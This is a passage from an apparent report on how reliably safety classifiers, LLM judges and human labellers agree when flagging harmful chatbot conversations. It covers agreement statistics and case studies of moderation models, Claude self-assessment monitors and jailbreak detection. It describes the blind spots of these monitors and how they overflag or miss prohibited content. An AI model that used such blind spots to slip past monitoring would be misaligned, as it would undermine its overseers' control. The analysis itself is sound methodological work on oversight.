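None of these statistics measures whether the labels are right. If classifier A has no randomness and is run twice on the same conversations, the two sets of labels will have a kappa of 1, even though eleven out of twelve flags are wrong. Different models can also make some of the same errors, which raises their agreement. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), language models marked answers to riddles from many cultures. The models agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but two of the models shared about two-thirds of their errors, and individual models rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one.

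Low agreement doesn't show that a classifier is poor, either. A and B each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag only 1% of other conversations, but their kappa is 0.07. Each flags eleven times as many conversations as there are violations, and they disagree about more than nine in ten of the conversations that either one flags. Because their totals are the same, a provider that compared only the totals would wrongly think the classifiers had confirmed each other.

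When reference labels exist, measuring accuracy directly makes more sense. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the right answer is known. They recommend Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The two always rank classifiers in the same order. Unlike kappa, neither changes when the mix of cases changes, provided the classifier's error rates stay the same. In one of their examples, two classifiers check a set in which 8.3% of items are violations. The first catches 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the other items. The second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second has higher ordinary accuracy, but the first has a higher J, 0.61 to 0.49.

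Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different AI models misbehave, and J suits that purpose because it gives the fraction of a true difference between models that appears in the classifier's counts. J is less suited to choosing a classifier for a rare harm. If A's specificity rose from 99% to 99.9%, its false flags would fall by 90%, but its J would rise only from 0.89 to 0.90.

The reference labels also depend on whether the model is meant to match an expert, a particular group of annotators or a range of opinions, as *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) observes. A classifier could match a safety team's judgments of "emotional dependence" almost perfectly and still be wrong by a psychiatrist's definition.

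### Why a validation result may not carry over

Because random samples contain so few violations, developers usually add more to the sets they use for validation. This is sensible, but it changes the agreement statistics even if the classifiers behave exactly as they do on live traffic. Here are A and B again, with the same error rates throughout:

| Violations in the data | Percent agreement | AC1 | Cohen's kappa | Positive agreement | Jaccard overlap |
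|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 89% | 80% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 82% | 69% |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.98 | 0.42 | 43% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.98 | 0.07 | 8% | 4% |

A developer could measure a kappa of 0.80 between two classifiers on a test set with equal numbers of violations and innocent conversations, but only 0.07 on ordinary traffic, where violations are much rarer. Percent agreement and AC1 rise as kappa falls, and are highest where the classifiers' flags overlap least. Positive agreement and the Jaccard overlap fall along with kappa, so using them instead doesn't solve the problem. Any of these figures means little unless the developer also reports how common the category was in the data.

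If prevalence and separate error rates are stated, a reader can roughly estimate kappa at other prevalences. For two classifiers with equal error rates and independent errors, kappa is J² × p × (1 − p) / (f × (1 − f)), where p is prevalence and f is the share each one flags. At 0.1% prevalence, p is 0.001 and f is 0.01089, which gives 0.07 again. Real classifiers rarely make independent errors, so the formula shows how prevalence affects kappa but does not reliably predict its value. Violations in enriched sets may also be more blatant than those in live traffic, in which case sensitivity will be lower on live traffic.

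### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Papers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. Other scales use different words, so the veterinary examiners' kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on this scale but "poor" on two others. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, though it is the top of Landis and Koch's "moderate" range.

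The choice of statistic can also change the verbal rating of agreement. Henestrosa and colleagues report a kappa of 0.574, which is "moderate", and a linearly weighted kappa of 0.655 for the same labels, which would be "substantial". Linear weights assume ordered categories, but these (refusal, reinforcing, corrective and ambivalent) have no obvious order. Using kappa's verbal scale for AC1 is worse, since AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data. Vach and Gerke call switching to AC1 while keeping kappa's wording an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

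A term such as "substantial" can fit the agreement coefficient and still mislead readers about a particular category. The 2026 *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study of donated conversations, reports "substantial" agreement between its classifiers and a researcher who labelled 194 conversations by hand. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that the researcher had labelled Expressing, but only 35% of its Expressing labels matched the researcher's. It therefore labelled about 2.2 times as many conversations Expressing as the researcher did.

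## How much labellers disagree about real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's labels with human readers' labels for the same messages. The model and the readers agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed isolation (a kappa of 0.90), but no better than chance on which ones told the user that other people admired them (0.00). Other comparisons of labellers vary nearly as much. They also use different statistics and reference labels, so a higher figure in one study than in another doesn't always mean closer agreement.

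### A word list against a moderation model

Zeng and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons, looking for hostility towards chatbots in about 1.5 million user messages. These come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection gathered between April and August 2023, largely on a website where visitors test chatbots against each other. Many of those visitors were trying to provoke the models, so the flag rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

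One of the two detectors was a word list with patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). For most categories, a match in a long message counted only if it was near the beginning or end, to avoid flagging text the user had pasted in. The other was OpenAI's moderation model, whose labels come with the collection. For the main comparison, Zeng and colleagues used only its flags for harassment and hate.

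| | Moderation model flags | Moderation model does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list flags | 3,240 | 28,515 | 31,755 |
| Word list does not flag | 13,244 | 1,453,474 | 1,466,718 |
| Total | 16,484 | 1,481,989 | 1,498,473 |

The detectors agreed on 97.2% of messages, but kappa was 0.122 and the Jaccard overlap was 0.072. The word list flagged almost twice as many messages as the moderation model, but that difference alone would still allow a kappa of up to about 0.68. The moderation model flagged 10.2% of the messages that the word list flagged, and the word list flagged 19.7% of those that the moderation model flagged.

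At least one of these detectors flagged 3.00% of messages. Zeng and colleagues also give a figure of 4.96%, which counts every kind of moderation flag, including those for sexual and violent content. Under that broader definition, the same two detectors both flagged 12,258 messages, about 16% of those that either one flagged, which is more than double the overlap under the narrower definition.

To find out what the flagged messages contained, Zeng and colleagues gave samples to a third labeller, Claude Opus 4.8. Of 223 messages that only the moderation model had flagged for harassment or hate, Claude labelled 8.1% as hostile to the assistant. Most of the others were requests for toxic content, such as a racist joke. The word list's precision was 82.4% for jailbreaks, 30.0% for insults, 11.5% for profanity and 1.3% for hatred of a group (one correct flag in 76).

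Of the messages that both detectors flagged, 35.0% were hostile to the assistant. That is four times the share for the moderation model alone, but a provider that treated agreement as confirmation would still be wrong about nearly two messages in three. Many of the messages they both flagged were erotica and role-play that contained a lot of swearing.

One of the researchers checked Claude's labels by relabelling 107 items without seeing how Claude had labelled them. Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.62 for profanity and 0.57 for the messages that both detectors had flagged. The researcher and Claude agreed on all 22 of the relabelled messages that only the moderation model had flagged. In six of the eight disagreements, the researcher gave the positive label, so the precision figures may be slightly too low.

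Nearly all the messages in the table went unflagged by both detectors. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 of these and found four that the detectors had missed. At that rate, the detectors would have missed about 200,000 messages in total, compared with the 45,000 that at least one of them flagged. A sample of 29 is too small to support that estimate, and the 95% interval for the share of unflagged messages that were missed runs from 5.5% to 30.6%. But even 5.5% would mean about 80,000 missed messages.

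Repetition makes the agreement figures less reliable than 1.5 million messages would suggest. Of the flagged messages, 37.4% were exact copies of earlier ones, because people repeatedly paste the same jailbreaks. The word list flagged 6,403 messages as jailbreaks, but these contained only 2,199 different texts. If the moderation model had labelled a few frequently repeated texts differently, kappa could have changed noticeably.

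### Concern scores against Anthropic's safety classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues compared two systems that Anthropic runs on Claude.ai: its safety classifiers and the concern score from 1 to 5, for which they used the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used Clio to group a random sample of conversations into clusters, then calculated each cluster's average concern score and the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. Across clusters, the correlation between the two was 0.71, so a linear relationship with the concern score accounts for about half of the variation in flag rates (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

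They then looked at clusters where the two systems differed, treating the concern score as correct. The safety classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because these contain a lot of personal information and Anthropic's rules ban tracking people. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security or networks, and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, which are full of weapons and damage.

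The classifiers also seemed to miss some prohibited content. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's rules prohibited these too. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

The 31% does not measure the classifiers' sensitivity. A cluster's title describes what its conversations have in common, and some role-play with sensitive themes may break no rule. The concern score also makes mistakes, although it ranked conversations much as human reviewers did.

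A correlation between clusters can also hide disagreement within them. Suppose a cluster holds 1,000 role-play conversations, of which the classifiers flag 310 and Claude rates 310 as highly concerning. These could be the same 310 conversations or two sets with none in common. The cluster's flag rate is 31% either way, and its average concern score can be the same too, so the correlation can't distinguish perfect agreement from no overlap. A high correlation shows that both systems rate role-play as riskier than, say, legal questions.

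The correlation also doesn't show whether a particular flag is right or whether either system flags the right number of conversations. Halving the flag rate in every cluster would leave it at 0.71. Comparing averages does work well for finding kinds of conversation that the classifiers handled badly, which is what Tamkin and colleagues wanted to do.

### Self-assessment against a stronger classifier

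Zhang and colleagues compared Claude's self-assessment with a stronger prompted classifier, so the recall and false-positive rate they reported measure agreement between the two. Recall was 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations, so it must have been below 78% for the less urgent ones. The false-positive rate, which counts flags that the stronger classifier did not also give, was 1%.

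The overlap between the two sets of flags depends on how often the stronger classifier flags a conversation. If it flags one in ten, and the other classifier matches 78% of those flags with a false-positive rate of 1%, the Jaccard overlap is about 72% and kappa is 0.82. If it flags one in a thousand, the same two rates give an overlap of 7% and a kappa of 0.13, which is close to the result for the word list and the moderation model.

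A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), describes how Anthropic trained the system. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. Claude then practised in simulated conversations, where it earned rewards for things like naming the right kind of harm and giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's. Claude was therefore both trained and tested on how closely it matched a stronger model's judgements.

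In a comparison of four models of different sizes, the share of the stronger classifier's flags that a model matched rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate of 1%. This is good evidence that larger models learn the task better, but weaker evidence that they detect more real misuse, because a model that copied the stronger classifier perfectly would score 100% while repeating all its mistakes. As 凤凰网 notes, a student model can't detect harms that its teacher misses. If the classifier used for the test also misses those harms, they won't lower the student's score.

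Another experiment suggests that Claude learned more than a list of forbidden topics. The researchers removed every example of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested Claude on the missing category. It performed almost as well, and still caught more than 80% of the fraud cases.

In one investigation, self-assessment identified more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and Anthropic passed evidence to NCMEC. Cases like this confirm that particular flags were correct, but they don't establish an error rate.

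### People and a model reading the same chat logs

Moore and colleagues did include people, and they chose difficult material. They used chat logs from 19 people, who were either users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically or family members of such users. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a user's belief that they had invented faster-than-light travel. The logs contain 391,562 messages. To describe them, the researchers wrote 28 codes, which are yes-or-no labels for single messages, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient".

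A version of Google's Gemini 3 read each message along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. The threshold for a flag was 7 for most codes and 9 for the others, including those about harm. To test the labels, the researchers took ten messages that the model had flagged for each code and ten random ones, 560 in all. Three of the researchers read each message without seeing the model's label.

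Over all 560 messages, kappa was 0.566 between the model and the majority of the three readers, and 0.613 among the readers themselves. Moore and colleagues call these comparable, but the comparison slightly favours the model, because a majority label cancels out some of the mistakes a single reader makes and is therefore easier to agree with than the individual labels behind the 0.613. The readers had also spent three rounds refining the codes together, so people new to the task would probably agree less.

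The overall figures hide large differences between the codes:

| Code | Model and majority of readers (kappa) | Readers among themselves (kappa) |
|---|---:|---:|
| User expresses isolation | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| User expresses violent thoughts | 0.80 | 0.79 |
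| User endorses a delusion | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Chatbot facilitates self-harm | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot gives the user or chat grand significance | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot expresses platonic affinity | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 0.00 | −0.11 |

The readers could hardly agree with each other about grand significance and platonic affinity, so the model's low scores on those codes don't show that it is a worse labeller than they are. The readers could apply the code for facilitating violence, but the model couldn't. All three readers agreed on 19 of the 20 messages, and the majority accepted only three of the ten messages the model flagged. Of the 27 codes for which both kappas exist, 16 showed lower agreement between the model and the majority than among the readers.

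With 20 messages per code, these figures are rough. If the readers had accepted one more of the model's flags for suicidal thoughts, or the model had not made one of the flags they rejected, kappa would have been about 0.90 instead of 0.80. In the bottom row, kappa is zero partly because the code is rare. The model flagged two of those 20 messages and the majority flagged none, so they agreed on 90% of them.

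The model mostly erred by flagging too many messages. It flagged 299 of the 560, compared with 191 for the majority of readers, and missed only eight that the majority had flagged. This gives a sensitivity of 96%, but half the messages were chosen because the model had flagged them, which left fewer chances for it to miss any. On the 280 random messages, the model flagged 19 of the 25 that the majority had flagged, or 76%, and 30 others, so it flagged about twice as many as the majority did. Kappa on these messages was 0.45 for the model and 0.56 among the readers.

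Because suicidal and violent thoughts are sensitive, two of the researchers also read every message the model had flagged for either one. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). In the 20-message test, the model had the same kappa for both codes, and eight of its ten flags had been right for each. The full review measured only precision, since nobody checked the hundreds of thousands of unflagged messages for cases the model had missed.

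The researchers did not do this for the other codes. They report that chatbots claimed to be sentient in 21.2% of their messages and ascribed grand significance in 37.5%. The model and the readers agreed closely on the first code, but the majority accepted only four of the model's 13 flags in the test of the second, so the second figure is much less reliable. The finding that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases seems to rest on the code for facilitating violence, for which the majority accepted only three flags in ten. Flags that come straight after a user has expressed violent thoughts may be more reliable, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

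The majority was sometimes wrong too. One chatbot told a user, "I feel your feet on the Earth". Two of the three readers decided the chatbot was not misrepresenting its abilities, but when the researchers reviewed the disagreement, they thought it probably was. They also suggest that models may be better than people at spotting when a chatbot is summarising the user. Moore and colleagues recommend a "healthy uncertainty" about any published proportion that depends on a model's labels, including their own.

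### Models that report too much harm

The tendency to flag more than people do appears again in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), which tested whether models would help users get around unjust or absurd rules, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. A language model wrote the 1,290 requests, so the study measures agreement about realistic conversations rather than real ones. GPT-5.4 judged the replies of 18 versions of various models, and two people checked 200 of its judgements.

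The judge agreed with each reviewer at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other on whether a reply helped, refused outright or deflected the request. The judge's kappa was 0.89 with one reviewer and 0.93 with the other, and the reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.88.

The judge agreed less with the reviewers on whether a refusal cited some harm apart from breaking the rule, such as physical danger from bypassing a safety device. Kappa was 0.56 with one reviewer and 0.50 with the other, because the judge often found such harms where the reviewers did not. It reported a harm of this kind in about 70% of the replies that failed to help, which Pattison and colleagues consider probably too high. The reviewers' agreement of 0.88 covers only the type of reply, so it can't be used to tell how much of the disagreement about harm comes from an ambiguous question.

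Yet whenever the judge labelled a reply as citing no separate harm, the reviewers' consensus matched. On this evidence, only its negative labels are reliable. A researcher could use the judge to find refusals that rest only on the rule, as Pattison and colleagues do, but counting its positive labels would overstate how often models gave a separate harm as their reason.

Anthropic ran into a more extreme case involving a much rarer harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check the affected conversations for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse,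 though a few conversations contained information that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

The 62 flags may have been correct, since Claude was told to look for harmful content, which a conversation can contain without anyone intending harm. The testers' conversations presumably contained plenty of it. But 1,197 would have been badly wrong as a count of attempted misuse, and this became clear only from reading the transcripts and knowing who had written them.

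### Ordinary categories of use

People also disagree about labels unrelated to harm. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* tested its classifiers against human labels for 149 WildChat conversations, and the labellers often disagreed with one another. Even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether a message is for work, since a question about a spreadsheet formula might concern a company's accounts or a family's holiday budget.

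A sample of 149 is reasonable for a question with two common answers, but small for a long list of categories. Spread evenly over the study's 24 topics, it would give about six conversations per topic, so one disagreement would change a topic's result by about 17 percentage points. If Expressing were as common in WildChat as OpenAI found it in ChatGPT, the sample would contain about 16 examples. Expressing was also the weak category in the later study of donated conversations.

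### Which labels agree well

Labellers agree most when the label records something that a person or chatbot openly says or does. Models and people agree closely about whether a user expresses isolation or suicidal thoughts, whether a chatbot declares romantic interest, and whether it helps or refuses. Similarly, the word list did well on jailbreaks because many of them reuse the same phrases.

Labellers agree much less on labels that require interpreting a message, such as whether a chatbot is offering friendship, inflating the user's importance or facilitating self-harm. On some of these labels, people agree with each other barely more than the model agrees with them. Two classifiers differed most on hostility, where one looked for abuse of the assistant and the other for any toxic content.

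Agreement about grave harms is mixed. Self-assessment matched a larger share of the stronger classifier's high-priority flags than of its flags overall, and Moore and colleagues' model was good at recognising suicidal thoughts. But the same model was poor at recognising when a chatbot had facilitated violence, which human readers found easy.

| Study | Labellers compared | Material | Statistic | Result |
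|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Word list and moderation model | 1.5 million user messages from 2023 | Kappa; Jaccard overlap | 0.122; 0.072 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 and one researcher | Messages flagged for profanity; messages flagged by both detectors | Kappa | 0.62; 0.57 |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude's concern scores and safety classifiers | Clusters of Claude.ai conversations | Correlation | 0.71 |
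| Zhang and colleagues | Self-assessment and a stronger prompted classifier | Conversations with Claude Fable 5 | Share of the stronger classifier's flags matched, at a 1% false-positive rate | 78% overall; 94% of high-priority flags |
| Moore and colleagues | Gemini 3 and the majority of three readers | 560 messages from users who reported harm | Kappa | 0.57 overall; 0.00 to 0.90 by code |
| Moore and colleagues | The readers among themselves | The same 560 messages | Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 overall; −0.11 to 0.93 by code |
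| Pattison and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and each of two reviewers | 200 replies to invented requests | Kappa | Type of reply: 0.89 and 0.93; separate harm: 0.56 and 0.50 |
| Pattison and colleagues | The two reviewers | The same 200 replies | Kappa | Type of reply: 0.88 |
| The Next Web | Claude Sonnet 5 and Anthropic staff | 62 transcripts flagged as high risk | Share that staff found clearly concerning | 0% |
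| *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) | Human labellers among themselves | 149 WildChat conversations | None | Frequent disagreement |

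## Why labellers disagree

Labellers who agree about what happened in a conversation can still disagree about whether it was harassment. Many content policies define a category in one or two sentences and leave each labeller to decide the borderline cases.

### Definitions that leave cases open

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tried to settle those cases in advance by writing much longer definitions. Their definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and most of the rest is exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases.

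For each category, labellers also judge both whether the user intended harm and whether harmful material appeared. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows intent even if the model refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread may intend no harm and still receive harassing material. If each category has only one label, two labellers can disagree about both conversations because one is judging the user's intent and the other the text.

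Berlin and Swanda of Cisco had people and models use the long definitions to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing AI models. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 three people disagreed on among themselves when labelling the user's intent, and gives the same figure for three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
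|---|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

In a set of 392 conversations, the difference for harassment is about two. Only the gap for non-violent crime is large, and much of it may come from a single rule. The definition covers piracy, but three of the four people who labelled the set did not flag a user's question about how to download a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases, and the three people in the comparison disagreed on only about 118 conversations in total. The researchers think these annotators relied on a feeling that piracy isn't really a crime.

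They also examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found that the people repeatedly made two mistakes. One was to pick the single category that seemed to fit best, although a conversation could belong to several. For example, a request for a note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs met every condition for harassment, but two of the four annotators did not flag it, probably because they thought of it as hate speech. The other was to flag requests that sounded alarming but did not meet the definition, such as one for a bomb threat with no identifiable target.

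On real conversations from WildChat, the models disagreed much less when they used the long definitions. With a one-paragraph definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed about intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations, more than the roughly 9 per 1,000 that Cisco labels as harassment in its own traffic. With the long definition, they disagreed in 1.0 per 1,000. Some of that drop probably comes from flagging less, since models that flag almost nothing rarely disagree. Under the long definition, labellers should flag harassment only when every condition is unambiguously met, and in some comparisons as few as 16 conversations qualified.

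Models can also agree on a bad rule. The first version of the harassment definition excluded political criticism of public figures. When Berlin and Swanda tested it on HarmBench, it missed 26 conversations that the annotators had called harassment, including 23 that all four had flagged. Of the 26, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. This disagreement between people and models exposed the problem with the rule, and after several rounds of revision the share missed fell from 65% to 48%. A long definition gets models to apply one rule consistently, but people still have to decide whether it is the right rule.

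The three strongest models still had 191 disagreements under the final definitions. In most of those that the researchers audited, the models cited different provisions, all of them real, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. In one case, a user said they wanted to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own machines "for learning", and asked how to make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus accepted the explanation, but the five other models in the test flagged the request.

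### Answers in the middle

Labellers can also disagree about a category between two extremes, because they differ in how mixed a case must be to belong there. Henestrosa and colleagues defined an "ambivalent" reply as one that both sympathises with the user's bad behaviour and objects to it, typically in the form "I understand, however". Many replies begin with some sympathy but mostly object. GPT-4o usually labelled these by their main message, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often called them ambivalent.

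This one difference explains nearly all the disagreement between the two models. They gave different labels to 87 of 767 replies, and the published totals imply that in 78 of those cases GPT-4o chose "corrective" and Claude chose "ambivalent". Three human annotators with relevant expertise also found the categories hard and were unanimous on only 28 of 55 replies, although that sample contained far more unusual replies than the full set.

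Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar split when six models rated requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. The requests sought automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. Gemma rated 59% of them dual-use, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 14% that way. Neither is clearly mistaken, since most financial advice could be misused.

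### Questions that presuppose a problem

The question itself can produce a positive label. After its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic warned that if a facet is a question about what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will name something, however small, even when nothing did. Its guidance gives the invented example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. If a user asks for book recommendations, Claude might infer that they prefer sitting down and therefore dislike running.

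A second bias enters when Claude names the clusters. The instructions for that step slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude already tends to "assume the worst" when it characterises harms. It may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". This bias helps investigators who would rather read a few harmless clusters than overlook a harmful one, but the resulting descriptions are a poor basis for counting.

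Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option, or running a separate classifier first and asking the question only about the conversations it flags. The guidance doesn't include measurements of how much either remedy changes the results.

### How much the labeller sees

The same request can deserve different labels depending on what came before it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own but worrying after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, sometimes in a separate conversation. ChatGPT can now draw on "safety summaries", short notes about such signs that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. A labeller who has read these notes may correctly flag a request, while another who has seen only the request correctly leaves it unflagged.

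More context isn't always better, however. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used GPT-5-mini to rate whether each reply suited the message it answered. The model received a description of the user's situation but not the earlier conversation, because a string of good or bad replies might have influenced its rating of the next one. Withholding earlier messages makes sense for rating individual replies, but not for detecting a harmful project spread over several messages.

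Context can also affect people and models differently. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd workers who had rated comments on news sites. The study measured how much more often a reply was labelled toxic when the comment it answered was toxic. The ratio was 2.48 for people who saw each reply alone and 3.36 for people who also saw the comment above it. In every model's labels, the link was weaker when the model could see that comment.

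The equivalent choice for a word list is how much of a message to search. When Zeng and colleagues counted matches anywhere in a long message, their list flagged 27% to 33% more messages for profanity, insults, threats and sexual content, largely because of pasted books, fiction and code.

### Wording, layout and thresholds

Two prompts can contain the same definition and still produce very different counts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with one shared definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each to the same replies from six models. Sonnet judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, depending on the prompt. Some prompts asked Sonnet to assess each claim separately and others asked for one overall judgement, but this mattered less than the phrasing. Two prompts with the same structure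 gave 13.3% and 33.3%. Among other differences in wording, one addressed Sonnet as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and the other as a "seasoned content safety specialist".

Most of this variation came from copyright. Across the 12 prompts, the share of copyright replies judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The replies were to requests from HarmBench, the set on which Cisco's annotators disagreed about piracy. Prompt wording seems to matter most where people have no settled view, for instance on whether paraphrasing a copyrighted text does harm. The share for harassment didn't vary because Sonnet judged no harassment replies harmful with any prompt. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate.

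The way a task is presented also affects the labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) kept the definitions fixed and had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They varied only whether they presented tweets singly or in batches of six, whether they asked the two questions together or separately, and whether they asked the models to state their confidence. Batching lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. It raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would work for all of them. Asking for confidence raised the offensive share by 2.3 points.

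People also react to layout, but differently from models. When both questions appeared together, the share of tweets that people labelled offensive fell by 6.0 points, while the share that the models labelled offensive rose by 2.7 points. Testing a question on people therefore doesn't show how a model will respond to it.

Small models can be sensitive to details that carry no meaning. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of ethics questions, the swap reduced Gemma-2-9B's false alarms from 26% to 4% but raised its misses from 6% to 46%.

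When a category is a matter of degree, labellers also set different thresholds. In Yue's study, crowd workers called 7.6% of the news comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% and a small Qwen model flagged 57%. A provider can remove that difference by adjusting the thresholds until every labeller flags the same number, but the labellers may still flag different comments.

One reason for this, Yue found, is that language models mistake direct address for hostility. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% respectively. All seven models in the study had this bias, and it remained when Yue set each model to flag only as many comments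 as the crowd did. Haiku also had the bias on Reddit and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots, so it may matter little for monitoring assistants. However, other surface features of those conversations could have the same effect.

### Language

A translation should get the same label as the original. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested this with six models by translating requests and replies from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. When the models judged whether replies about violence and other overt harms were safe, agreement across the six languages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.75 and 0.80 for four of the models. For replies to the regulated-advice requests, no model scored above 0.58.

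The scores are low partly because some models seldom called advice unsafe. Command-A gave the same label across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because alpha, like kappa, is low when flags are rare and don't overlap. Google Translate produced the translations, so some of the inconsistency may be due to changes in meaning.

### New versions and repeated runs

A provider that replaces its classifier with a newer model may get different counts even if its policy stays the same. On Reiter and colleagues' tweets, OpenAI's older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8% as hate speech, while GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares the 30% of items that old and new versions of three open models each scored highest. Changing the version altered that selection by 12 to 35 percentage points more than running the same version twice.

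A provider also can't assume that newer models are stricter. In the same study, a more capable DeepSeek model was more lenient than the cheaper one it might replace, while the more capable of two GPT models was stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that all five model updates it covers changed how severely the models marked essays, and the direction varied even within one model family. If misuse classifiers shift in the same way, a trend in a published misuse rate would be hard to interpret. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends relabelling a fixed set of items at every version change, so that researchers can see any shift before they rely on the new labels.

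A model may also judge the same text differently when it is run again. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two GPT models asked to repeat their judgements had flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0 should remove the randomness, but the rates were still 2.8% and 7.9%, probably because of tiny rounding differences in how the provider's computers process requests.

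This randomness affects prevalence estimates much less than the other causes do, because random flips largely cancel out over thousands of items. The table gives Reiter and colleagues' estimates of how much each source of variation moves the share of tweets labelled positive, as a standard deviation in percentage points.

| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which 3,000 tweets are sampled | 0.75 | 0.86 |
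| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 6.93 |

A team that tests its classifier only by running it twice would miss the larger disagreements. Repeated runs agreed with a median kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.76 between task designs and 0.54 between the models and the human majority. The models' stated confidence didn't reveal the disagreement with people either, because it predicted whether a model would repeat its label much better than whether people would agree with it.

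### Should there be one correct label?
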